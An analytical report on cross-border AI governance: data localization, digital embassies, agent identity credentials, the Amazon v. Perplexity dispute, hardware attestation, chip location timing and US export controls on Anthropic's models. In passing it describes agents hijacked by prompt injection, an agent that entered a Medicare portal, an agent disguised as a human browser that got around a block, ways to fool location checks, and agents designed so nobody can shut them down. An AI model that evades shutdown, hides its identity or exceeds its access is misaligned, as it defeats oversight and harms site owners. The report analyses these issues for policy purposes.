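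These results come from a model of the world economy, and some of its inputs come from a small survey of businesses, which have a reason to report high costs. Companies in that survey estimated that their data-management costs increased by 15% to 55%, depending on the rule. None of the scenarios isolates AI, which needs expensive chips for processing that data storage doesn't. A country that requires local inference may also wait longer for new models, since cloud companies tend to launch them in their largest regions first.

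Industry groups are the most vocal opponents of data localization. *Invisible Engines* (2026), a set of talking points from CSI, a lobby group for American service exporters, argues that localization forces companies to buy duplicate hardware and makes it harder to spot cyberattacks worldwide. The second point has some merit, because security teams look for patterns across countries. CSI also says, without giving a source, that the number of countries with such rules has nearly doubled in a decade. *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021), from ITIF, a think tank that campaigns against the rules, counted 144 restrictions in 62 countries.

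In *Data Sovereignty*, Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth (2026) found, using data on more than 150 countries, that countries that export many digital services adopt fewer strict data rules, especially where voters and firms can hold governments to account. Governments seem to avoid strict rules where their own companies would bear much of the cost.

### What governments get in return

Access for regulators is the best-supported reason for keeping data at home, but a government can often get access without dictating where the data is stored. Denmark required companies to keep their accounts in the country until 2015, when it began requiring them to make the accounts available to the authorities on request instead. Brazil lets banks use foreign cloud services if its central bank has an agreement with the foreign supervisor and the bank states in advance which countries will hold the data. Such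 rules work for companies that will answer a request, but if a company won't, a local server is more useful because the police can seize it.

Storing data in the country provides less security than it seems to. Local storage makes it harder for a foreign government to seize data physically, but that government can still order one of its own companies to retrieve them. It also exposes all the data to a local disaster. Ukraine changed its law a week before the Russian invasion of 2022 so that it could move government data to clouds abroad, and a Russian missile hit a government data centre soon afterwards.

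Localization can also give a state bargaining power, because a company with a data centre in the country has something to lose there, unlike Clearview in Europe. But the state gains this power only over companies willing to build or rent a data centre, which are mostly the large providers that already answer regulators' letters.

Data localization does not keep out agents that come in from abroad. The Medicare files that OpenAI's agent read were already on an Australian government system. Localization governs where residents' data go when residents and local companies use AI. Whether a foreign user's agent can get into a domestic website depends on access controls, and a local server can be as easy to reach as a foreign one.

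### Digital embassies

Under a "digital embassy", a host country agrees that another country's law will govern data or computing in a data centre on its soil. The guest country thus tries to keep legal control over systems located abroad. Estonia, which fears losing its own servers in an attack, keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg under a treaty that protects the premises much like those of an embassy. Bahrain instead passed a law that lets foreign law apply to data in approved cloud centres, according to *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain.

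Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law, still a draft when the Forum wrote in May 2026, would extend the idea from storage to AI computing. It has three types of hub:

- A private hub is a dedicated site that operates only under the guest country's law.
- An extended hub lets an operator or its customers run their work there under the guest country's law.
- A virtual hub is a shared data centre in which foreign customers' work comes under the authority of their chosen foreign state.

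Depending on the type of arrangement, either the guest government would need a treaty with Saudi Arabia or the operator would need approval from a Saudi regulator. The Forum presents these arrangements as a way for countries short of land or electricity to get computing power without giving up control.

The guest's control depends on the host's continued goodwill, since the host supplies the electricity and polices the area outside the building. It also depends on which company runs the machines. If an American cloud company operated a hub for a European government, US authorities could still use the CLOUD Act to demand any data the company controlled.

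Digital embassies would also remove a point of control for everyone else. In the flight booking, the country hosting the servers could order the cloud company to cut off a customer. A host that has promised to apply only the guest's law gives up some of that power. If an agent in a Saudi hub damaged a system in Germany, German authorities might have to ask the guest country for help instead of Saudi Arabia.

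## Can a country require foreign AI agents to identify themselves?

If an agent on a Saudi server damages a system in Germany, the German authorities have to find out who ran it before they can ask any government for help. The agent's network address may lead them only to a data centre. They could identify the operator from an agent identity, a checkable record that ties an agent to the person or company responsible for it and to what it is allowed to do.

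A country that requires foreign agents to carry such a record would have to rely on domestic websites and banks to turn away agents without one. The main schemes so far don't require this. China's is voluntary. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and rules in five jurisdictions, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found no US federal law on AI identity and noted that the EU designed its identity wallet for citizens, not agents.

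### Opening a bank account, check by check

Suppose a furniture maker in Vietnam asks an American company's agent to open an account at a German bank.

The agent starts with a key pair, two long numbers that are mathematically linked. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

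The agent signs each request it sends to the bank's website. The signature covers details such as the site's address and an expiry time, so a thief who copies it can't use it on another site or after it expires. The bank looks up the public key in the provider's published directory and verifies the signature in a fraction of a second.

A public key doesn't identify its owner. An issuer, such as a government agency or a certificate company, can sign a credential, a short record that links the agent's public key to the person or company behind it. The bank can verify the issuer's signature in the same way, but it has to decide for itself whether to trust the issuer.

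The furniture maker also signs a mandate listing what the agent may do, such as open one business account, hand over the company's registration papers and deposit up to €5,000 before Friday. Before acting, the bank checks whether the issuer has revoked the credential, for instance because someone stole the key.

| Check | What the bank learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | Whether it has dealt with this key before | Who holds the key |
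| Signed request | The holder of the key sent this request | Whether the holder stole the key |
| Credential | An issuer links the key to a named person or company | How carefully the issuer checked, and whether the named person is a front for someone else |
| Mandate | The customer allowed this kind of action | Whether the agent is doing what the customer wanted |
| Revocation | The issuer has not withdrawn the credential | Whether there is a problem that nobody has reported yet |

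Money-laundering law still requires the bank to identify its customer, so the bank needs the furniture maker's own documents as well as the agent's.

The mandate leaves the widest gap, because the bank can refuse a €50,000 transfer that exceeds it but can't spot a harmful act that stays within its limits. A credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Hidden instructions in a web page can also redirect an agent, an attack called prompt injection, and the hijacked agent still has a valid key, credential and mandate. The bank also can't tell from the credential which model is running. That would take attestation, a signed statement from hardware about its software.

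Agents also pass work to other agents. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, works well for one step of delegation, from a user to an agent, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. Many companies can't tell their own agents apart. According to figures the survey cites, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

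Even a complete set of signatures may not settle who is liable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it. If the agent gave the German bank a forged document, a court would still have to decide whether the furniture maker or the American provider was liable.

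### Schemes on the web, in payments and in government

Websites can already verify which company operates a bot or agent if it signs its requests using Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that Cloudflare supports. OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests this way. The signature usually identifies the operator but not the user, so a website can recognize OpenAI's agent without identifying the person using it.

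Payment companies go further because they need to know who authorised a purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests to show merchants that an agent is genuine. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds mandates, in which the user signs what the agent may buy. Merchants and banks in almost every country have agreed to follow the card networks' rules, so a network, unlike a government, could require agents to identify themselves worldwide without a treaty. That requirement would miss agents that don't pay for anything, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

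In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards private companies mostly follow by choice, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre has also published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the paper set out five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, see the project as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming.

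EU law requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and many banks will have to accept it about a year later. The wallet holds official documents and lets people choose which details to reveal. Someone could in principle use it to sign an agent's mandate. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper by the people who built China's scheme, objects that users can choose to reveal nothing, that nobody can realistically approve each disclosure for an agent that makes thousands of decisions, and that the wallet gives the authorities no built-in way to trace a user who is unwilling or unavailable.

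Estonia's e-Residency programme is the closest existing equivalent to a visa for online activity. Since 2014 it has given foreigners a state-issued digital identity that lets them sign contracts and run an Estonian company from abroad. The identity is issued to a person, so an e-resident's agent would still need its own key and authority to act for that person.

### China's split between two agencies

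China's scheme is the most ambitious. It is meant to let the authorities trace an agent to its user without revealing the user's name to the businesses the agent deals with. Its builders scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026, and their paper has no data from real use.

The user first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry checks the user's face and sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body. The Center links that number to the public key of each agent the user registers and issues a credential. When an agent contacts a service that requires proof, it uses the credential to generate a new proof for that request. The service learns that a verified person is behind the agent and keeps a record, but it can't identify the person.

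An authority that wants to identify the user must first order the Center to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to match it to a name. Neither body holds both pieces of information, so a hacker or corrupt official who got into only one of them could not match agents to names. The builders call this "split-knowledge binding".

The split protects users from companies much better than from the state. The paper concedes that the Chinese government can compel both bodies and that no technical control would stop an improper order. The user isn't told. Each body logs only its own step, so no overseer can currently reconstruct a complete trace. The Center can also link all of a person's agents and disable them by revoking their credentials, which takes effect the next time a service checks. It is supposed to do so only when an authorised government agency asks, but the builders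 haven't settled which agencies qualify or how a user could appeal.

The scheme could also lead investigators to the wrong person. A criminal can pay someone to pass the face check and then register any number of agents in that person's name. Real-name systems have always produced a black market in verified accounts, and the scheme's builders expect one here too. If an agent creates helpers that share its key, the records can't show which one acted.

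### When an agent passes as a human

Identity checks work only if agents without credentials face consequences. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that voluntary adoption would fall short. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to ask for its credentials. Deceptive agents will lie about who they are. Some businesses prefer not to know who their customers are, either because the trade is illegal or because checking costs money and loses sales. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose requiring agents to present credentials when they take economically significant actions, and requiring businesses that deal with them to check. A business that didn't check could share liability for any harm the agent caused.

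But a person browsing a shop needs no credential, so an agent can avoid the check by passing as a person. A government could close that gap by requiring everyone to prove they are human, but this would inconvenience every visitor. British age checks drove many users to sites without them. The alternative is to detect agents by their behaviour. This worked almost perfectly on the seven agents in the flight-booking test, though most of them made no attempt to hide.

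How much this matters depends on the site. The German bank asks everyone for identity documents, so an agent gains little by posing as a human to open an account. It gains more if a customer gives it the login to an existing account. Anyone could visit the Medicare statistics site without an account, and a law requiring agents to identify themselves would not have kept OpenAI's agent out. A signed request could still have helped, because Services Australia could then have seen in the site's own logs whose agent it was, instead of having to wait for OpenAI's email.

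### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard it is for even a very large website to make AI agents identify themselves, as Amazon's terms require. In its complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making its Comet browser present itself as Google Chrome, so that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer". Amazon also alleges that when it put up a technical barrier, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

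The Chrome label is weaker evidence of deceit than it sounds. Browsers have long imitated each other because websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, and Chrome's own label also contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. The label is therefore nearly useless as identification, whereas a signed request would be hard to fake. But a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is an agent, because most human visitors don't sign their requests either.

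A district judge barred Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts in March 2026. The appeals court paused that order about a week later and threw it out on 4 August, ruling that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. It left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation matters because the appeals court limited its ruling to the facts before it.

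Contract law suits Amazon's purpose better in one respect, because the appeals court expressly left the company free to control access through its terms of service. But those terms bind its customers. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, worries that ordinary people could face serious legal risk if they must check every site's terms before sending an agent there. The judges had a similar concern about criminal law, because Amazon's reading of it could have made people who use agents into criminals.

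On 20 September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson arguing that such agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part.

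Amazon also has a commercial reason to want agents to identify themselves. Its search results include paid placements, which an agent can ignore. If agents must identify themselves, a shop can turn away the ones that cost it advertising money and admit its own. A government that makes identification compulsory would therefore give large websites a new power over their competitors, unless it also limits their reasons for refusing an agent.

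For a foreign provider, the American ruling would matter less than Amazon's technical ability to block its agent. Amazon might never collect on a judgment against a company abroad, but it could still block any agent it could recognise.

### Registering agents as companies

Arbel and colleagues propose to build identity into company law. People would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI agents would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action on its behalf would have legal effect only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys, so that a bank could verify a certificate in milliseconds.

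The registry could also record limits on each agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 per transaction or permission to operate in one market but not another. A limit on markets would work as a rough border control. If the furniture maker's A-corp had no authority to act in Germany, the German bank's check would fail.

The proposal also aims to deter the AI itself. Arbel and colleagues expect owners to lose track of what their agents do, so punishing owners won't always prevent harm. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. The agents running it would therefore have a reason to obey the law, whatever their goals. This argument assumes that agents respond to incentives roughly as firms do, and that they can't easily get resources outside the registry. A border authority doesn't have to rely on either assumption, because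 it mainly needs the owner's name.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability as a default, which is the weak point of their proposal for cross-border harm. If an owner abroad put €100 into an A-corp and its agents damaged a hospital, the hospital might recover only the €100. Businesses can refuse to trade with an A-corp that has so little money, but the hospital never agreed to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners liable in some cases, and are open to unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed. A country could also require insurance before letting a foreign A-corp act there, and domestic banks and websites could check for it along with the certificate.

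### Recognition between countries

A German bank can check a Vietnamese credential only if it trusts the Vietnamese issuer. A mutual recognition agreement, in which countries accept each other's credentials, would have to cover how strictly issuers check people, how quickly they share revocations, and when one country will reveal a user's identity at the other's request. The builders of China's scheme wrote in 2026 that no such agreement existed for agents.

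Credentials can be recognized across borders without a treaty. Browsers accept website certificates from issuers in many countries, and Arbel and colleagues use this system as a technical model. The risk is that one careless issuer can endanger users everywhere. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and issued a false certificate for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers then rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt.

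Governments have done this for people. Under EU law, public services in one member state must accept electronic identities that another has formally registered with the EU, including Estonia's e-Residency card. The Vietnamese furniture maker could therefore get an identity recognized across the EU by applying once to Estonia. Member states accepted this partly because they share a privacy law and a court.

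*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts that recognition will stop where courts don't trust each other. A country whose judges restrain the police should not reveal a user's identity to a country whose judges don't, so agent commerce would split between the two groups. The paper treats this prediction as a test of its framework, which future agreements will confirm or refute.

The prediction is convincing for unmasking the person behind an agent. A German court could hardly help Chinese police identify a dissident whose agent had posted an article. A German victim of a Chinese agent would in turn depend on Chinese authorities for a name, and could be refused. The prediction is less convincing for accepting credentials in ordinary trade. Payment cards already work between countries whose courts don't trust each other, because the merchant relies on the card network's promise to pay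 and seldom needs to know who the customer is. Low-value purchases by agents could work the same way. Opening bank accounts probably couldn't, because the bank must know the customer's name.

### Anonymity and small developers

People can read, shop and complain online without giving their names, and requiring agents to identify themselves could end that anonymity for people who use agents. Arbel and colleagues reply that a credential can work like a payment card. The merchant sees that the card is valid, but the bank keeps the cardholder's name private unless a legal order requires disclosure. China's scheme applies the same principle, except that the state holds the user's identity.

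The card comparison addresses only part of the objection. In China's scheme, an agent has the same public address at every service, so companies that pool their records could build a profile of everything it does. An agent that books dental appointments for one family reveals who the family is, even if its credential hides their identity. Governments also tend to extend powers to unmask users from serious crimes to minor ones.

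In a stronger design, several bodies each hold part of a key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal a name. The cryptography then blocks improper requests that a legal rule might let through. The builders of China's scheme admit that this design resists abuse better than theirs, but they doubt that the bodies would be independent, since one state would appoint them all. Placing the bodies in different countries would address that doubt, but each country could then obstruct a legitimate investigation.

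A simpler safeguard is to ask for identity only when an agent does something with legal consequences, such as opening an account, signing a contract or spending money. Agents could read public pages unidentified, as people do. That rule would protect privacy in most everyday use, but it would miss an agent that causes harm while appearing only to browse.

Small developers also complain that large providers can register with every issuer and card network, while a student who builds an agent around an open-weight model may find that no issuer will vouch for it. The problem is worse for developers in countries whose issuers nobody abroad recognises. Otsuka and colleagues found that identity products already use incompatible formats and trust different issuers, so one registration may not be enough.

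Issuers could reduce this burden by checking each person once and letting them add agents cheaply, as China's scheme does, although a criminal would then gain more from paying someone to register for them. Governments could also limit the duty to risky fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, as Arbel and colleagues describe. Website certificates became free for everyone after the non-profit Let's Encrypt automated them, but its certificates prove only that someone controls a web address, not who that person is. A similar free check for agents would let fraudsters through as well as the student.

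## Can anyone prove where a model runs and what is running?

A credential can name the company behind an agent, but the company could run a different model from the one a regulator tested, or run it in a country its contract doesn't mention. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its software, lets an outsider check which model is running. A trusted computer can check the location by timing how long the machine takes to answer a message.

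### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose a German hospital wants to send patients' notes to an American company's model, and a German regulator has approved one version of that model. The hospital can't inspect the company's data centre, so it uses remote attestation, which works over the internet.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia fuses such keys into its H100 AI chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).
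2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short code calculated from the whole of the software. Changing one character of the software produces a different hash.
3. The hospital sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the number and the hash together with its private key, so the company can't pass off an old reply as a new one.
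4. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one the regulator approved. If both match, it sends the notes, encrypted so that only the protected part of that machine can read them.

An AI server usually needs two such reports, because the model runs on an ordinary processor and one or more AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which Intel's hardware produces one report and Nvidia's produces the other, and the Nvidia chip releases its encryption keys only after both pass. The hospital therefore relies on two American manufacturers.

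The same hardware encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the data centre's operator never has. This technique, called confidential computing, protects the prompt, the answer and the model's parameters while the model is running. If the approved software keeps no copies, even the model's provider can't read the patients' notes, so it has little to hand over under the CLOUD Act. If the US authorities made the provider change the software, the hash would change and the hospital's check would fail.

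### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that a genuine chip loaded the approved software. It covers the model only if the measurement includes the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). Without such a list, a provider could swap the model without changing the software around it.

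The regulator also has to know what it is approving. Confidential computing can help with this too, because an agreed test program can examine a secret model and the hardware can sign the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. A regulator could test a foreign model this way without receiving a copy, and hospitals could then check that they were using the tested version.

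Attestation doesn't identify who directs the software. An agent has the same hash whether its user asks it to book a flight or search a government server for weaknesses. Attestation also doesn't cover what happens after launch, when the agent reads web pages and takes instructions, so prompt injection can redirect the agent without changing the software that the chip measured. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to prove that an agent's expected program is running, but proof that a safety filter is running doesn't show that the filter catches anything.

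The hospital also learns only about the machine that answered it. If the approved software forwards requests to another server, the attestation is accurate but the model may be running somewhere else, so someone has to read the software before approving it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) cites work in which researchers with physical access to the chips broke hardware protections of this kind.

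### Timing a signal

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. To check a chip's location, a landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends it a message. The chip signs a reply, and the server records how long the round trip took. Half of that time is the most the signal can have spent travelling in one direction, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

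A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's owner says it is in Malaysia. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. But it could be in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore.

A chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time, since cables take detours and the equipment along the route adds delay. A chip next door to the landmark could take 10 milliseconds to answer over a slow connection. A quick reply therefore proves that a chip is near, but a slow one is inconclusive. GPS is more precise, but its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

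Timing from several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance of every one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a rented cloud machine. The measurements were consistent with the true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones. One of the 169 measuring points returned a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place, so a landmark's location must be checked before its timings can be used.

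*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a regulator can get a tighter estimate from past records of how long signals usually take on each route. Unlike the limit set by the speed of light, this estimate can be wrong when signals don't take their usual time.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where companies have built many data centres.

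A relay can't make a distant chip look close just by passing messages along, because the round trip still includes the whole journey. But a nearby machine can make the chip look close if it can answer the timing check itself. Suppose the hospital times a server in Frankfurt without requiring a signature from the chip that runs the model. The server can answer at once and send the prompt to Virginia for inference. That detour adds at least 65 milliseconds, which nobody would notice in an answer that takes several seconds to write. A nearby machine could also answer for a distant chip if someone had extracted the chip's key. To rule out the Frankfurt case, the hospital needs the timed reply to be signed by an attested machine whose software doesn't forward prompts.

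Even a correct location may not reveal who controls a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. US rules treat this problem separately. Since 19 November 2026, data centres abroad have needed a licence to rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Inspectors need customer records to enforce that rule.

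### What companies offer in 2026

Customers can already buy confidential computing for AI. Until recently, it protected only one AI chip at a time, which excluded the largest models because they run on several chips together. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between chips. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the loss of speed from this protection at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

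Most customers of the large AI companies still can't use confidential computing to check a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell it to cloud customers, but not through the services where customers send prompts to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic did not document it for their services either, though Anthropic has published a design. Microsoft has a preview version, and smaller companies such as Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud sell finished products. *Beyond Training* estimates that large providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years, since the hardware is ready and they now need to build it into their products.

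Chip makers have begun to offer location checks as well. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that their records will support audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News adds that the tool's signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so older chips would need another method.

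### The American bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act would make the US government require checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Those two export-control measures would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. The final text was not yet public. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act is likely to become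 law if it stays in the bill.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to signal timing. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and periodic on-site inspections would count as one. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, a problem nuclear inspectors have long understood.

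The chip industry's objections to tracking now look weaker. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different answer from Nvidia's staff. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said they had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but its decision on Fleet Intelligence two weeks later fits his account. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip could not connect until someone had verified its licence.

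CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends signal timing, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It predicts that this combination will produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the shortcomings. For instance, if a smuggler keeps a chip offline, the regulator knows only that it has stopped responding.

### The same hardware can protect an agent from the state

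Confidential computing stops the owner of a machine from reading or altering the software that runs on it. The hospital wants this protection, but it also means that police trying to stop a harmful agent can't rely on the machine's owner, who would normally carry out their order.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who can step in when an agent has to stop. On an ordinary cloud service, the cloud company can shut down the machine, and a court can order it to. They contrast this with Spore.fun, a platform whose agents keep their private keys in protected memory on Phala, a network of computers with many independent owners. Programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, coordinate the work. The agents raise money by issuing their own digital tokens and can create new agents. Once an agent is running, even its developers can't read its keys or shut it down.

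Each participant can honestly say it is unable to help. The owner of a computer on the network can't see which agent it is hosting, and the chip's manufacturer can't access the protected memory remotely. The people who run the blockchain process every valid transaction without knowing its purpose. Hu and Rong call this "agentic sovereignty", by which they mean only that no single party can end the agent, not that it has any right to exist.

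Hu and Rong treat how hard an agent is to stop as a matter of degree. Truth Terminal, an AI whose social media posts attracted a $50,000 investment, used an account on X that the company could have suspended. Agents on Spore.fun also depend on others, because they must pay for computing and find buyers for their tokens. A state could put pressure on the exchanges where people trade those tokens, and police who found the right machines could unplug them, though the agent might restart elsewhere. Hu and Rong report no attempt by a government to stop such an agent, so their conclusion is based only on how the systems are designed.

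Attestation also offers a partial remedy. A regulator could approve only software that contains a shut-off switch or keeps a record for investigators, and the hash would then prove that the software had that feature. Hu and Rong similarly suggest building limits into agents before launch. This works for companies that want approval, but a developer who wants an agent that nobody can stop will leave the switch out.

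### Which border rules could rely on these checks

| Rule | What the checks could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals may use only a model that the regulator has tested | A genuine chip loaded that version | Whether its answers are safe |
| Companies must process certain data in the country | The machine is within a certain distance, and its software doesn't forward the data | Which side of a nearby border it is on |
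| Advanced chips must stay in approved countries | A chip that replies quickly is not far away | Where a silent chip is, and who rents it |
| Foreign agents may use domestic websites only if they run approved software | A willing provider's agent runs it | Agents that pose as human visitors |

The first two rules are the most promising because the provider wants the customer's business and the customer can refuse to send data until the checks pass. The rule on foreign agents is the weakest because it would not have kept OpenAI's agent off the open Medicare site, and neither would an identity requirement.

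All of these checks require trusting the manufacturer, which could use its certificates to make a false report look genuine. A German regulator would have to trust Intel and Nvidia, and therefore trust the US government not to make them sign something untrue. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and German hospitals already use American chips, so the extra trust is modest.

Rival powers are less likely to accept it. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims, which Nvidia denied, that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote shutdown function (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A law requiring Nvidia to add location checks would make such suspicions harder to dismiss. Huawei has developed its own version of confidential computing, so a Chinese provider could offer attestations from Huawei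 chips, but American and European regulators would then have to trust Huawei.

Signal timing requires less trust than attestation because a country can run landmark servers on its own soil and do the calculations itself. It still has to trust that nobody has copied the chip's key. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants an independent organisation to run the servers, but it would have the US Commerce Department certify that organisation. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might accept this arrangement as a condition of buying American chips. China would have no reason to, and would probably want its own landmarks and inspectors.

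## Can a country stop foreigners from using its AI models?

The United States can control foreign use of AI more directly than by tracking chips, because American companies make the strongest models and have to obey its orders. In June 2026, the government ordered one of them, Anthropic, to keep foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

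### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems against attack.

Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen or lawful resident, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore applied to foreigners living in America and to Anthropic's foreign staff.

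Anthropic shut off both models that day. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had begun checking some users' identity documents in April, but those checks would not have reliably shown who was a foreign person under the export rules. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic accepts driving licences, which often do not show citizenship. Passports can also mislead, because a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person under those rules.

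Many requests also come from software rather than directly from a person. A company may build Fable into its sales platform or run an agent that calls the model hundreds of times a day, and Anthropic sees only the company's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they might have to block foreign employees and contractors who reached the models indirectly through such tools. Every business that had built on Fable would then have to sort people by nationality.

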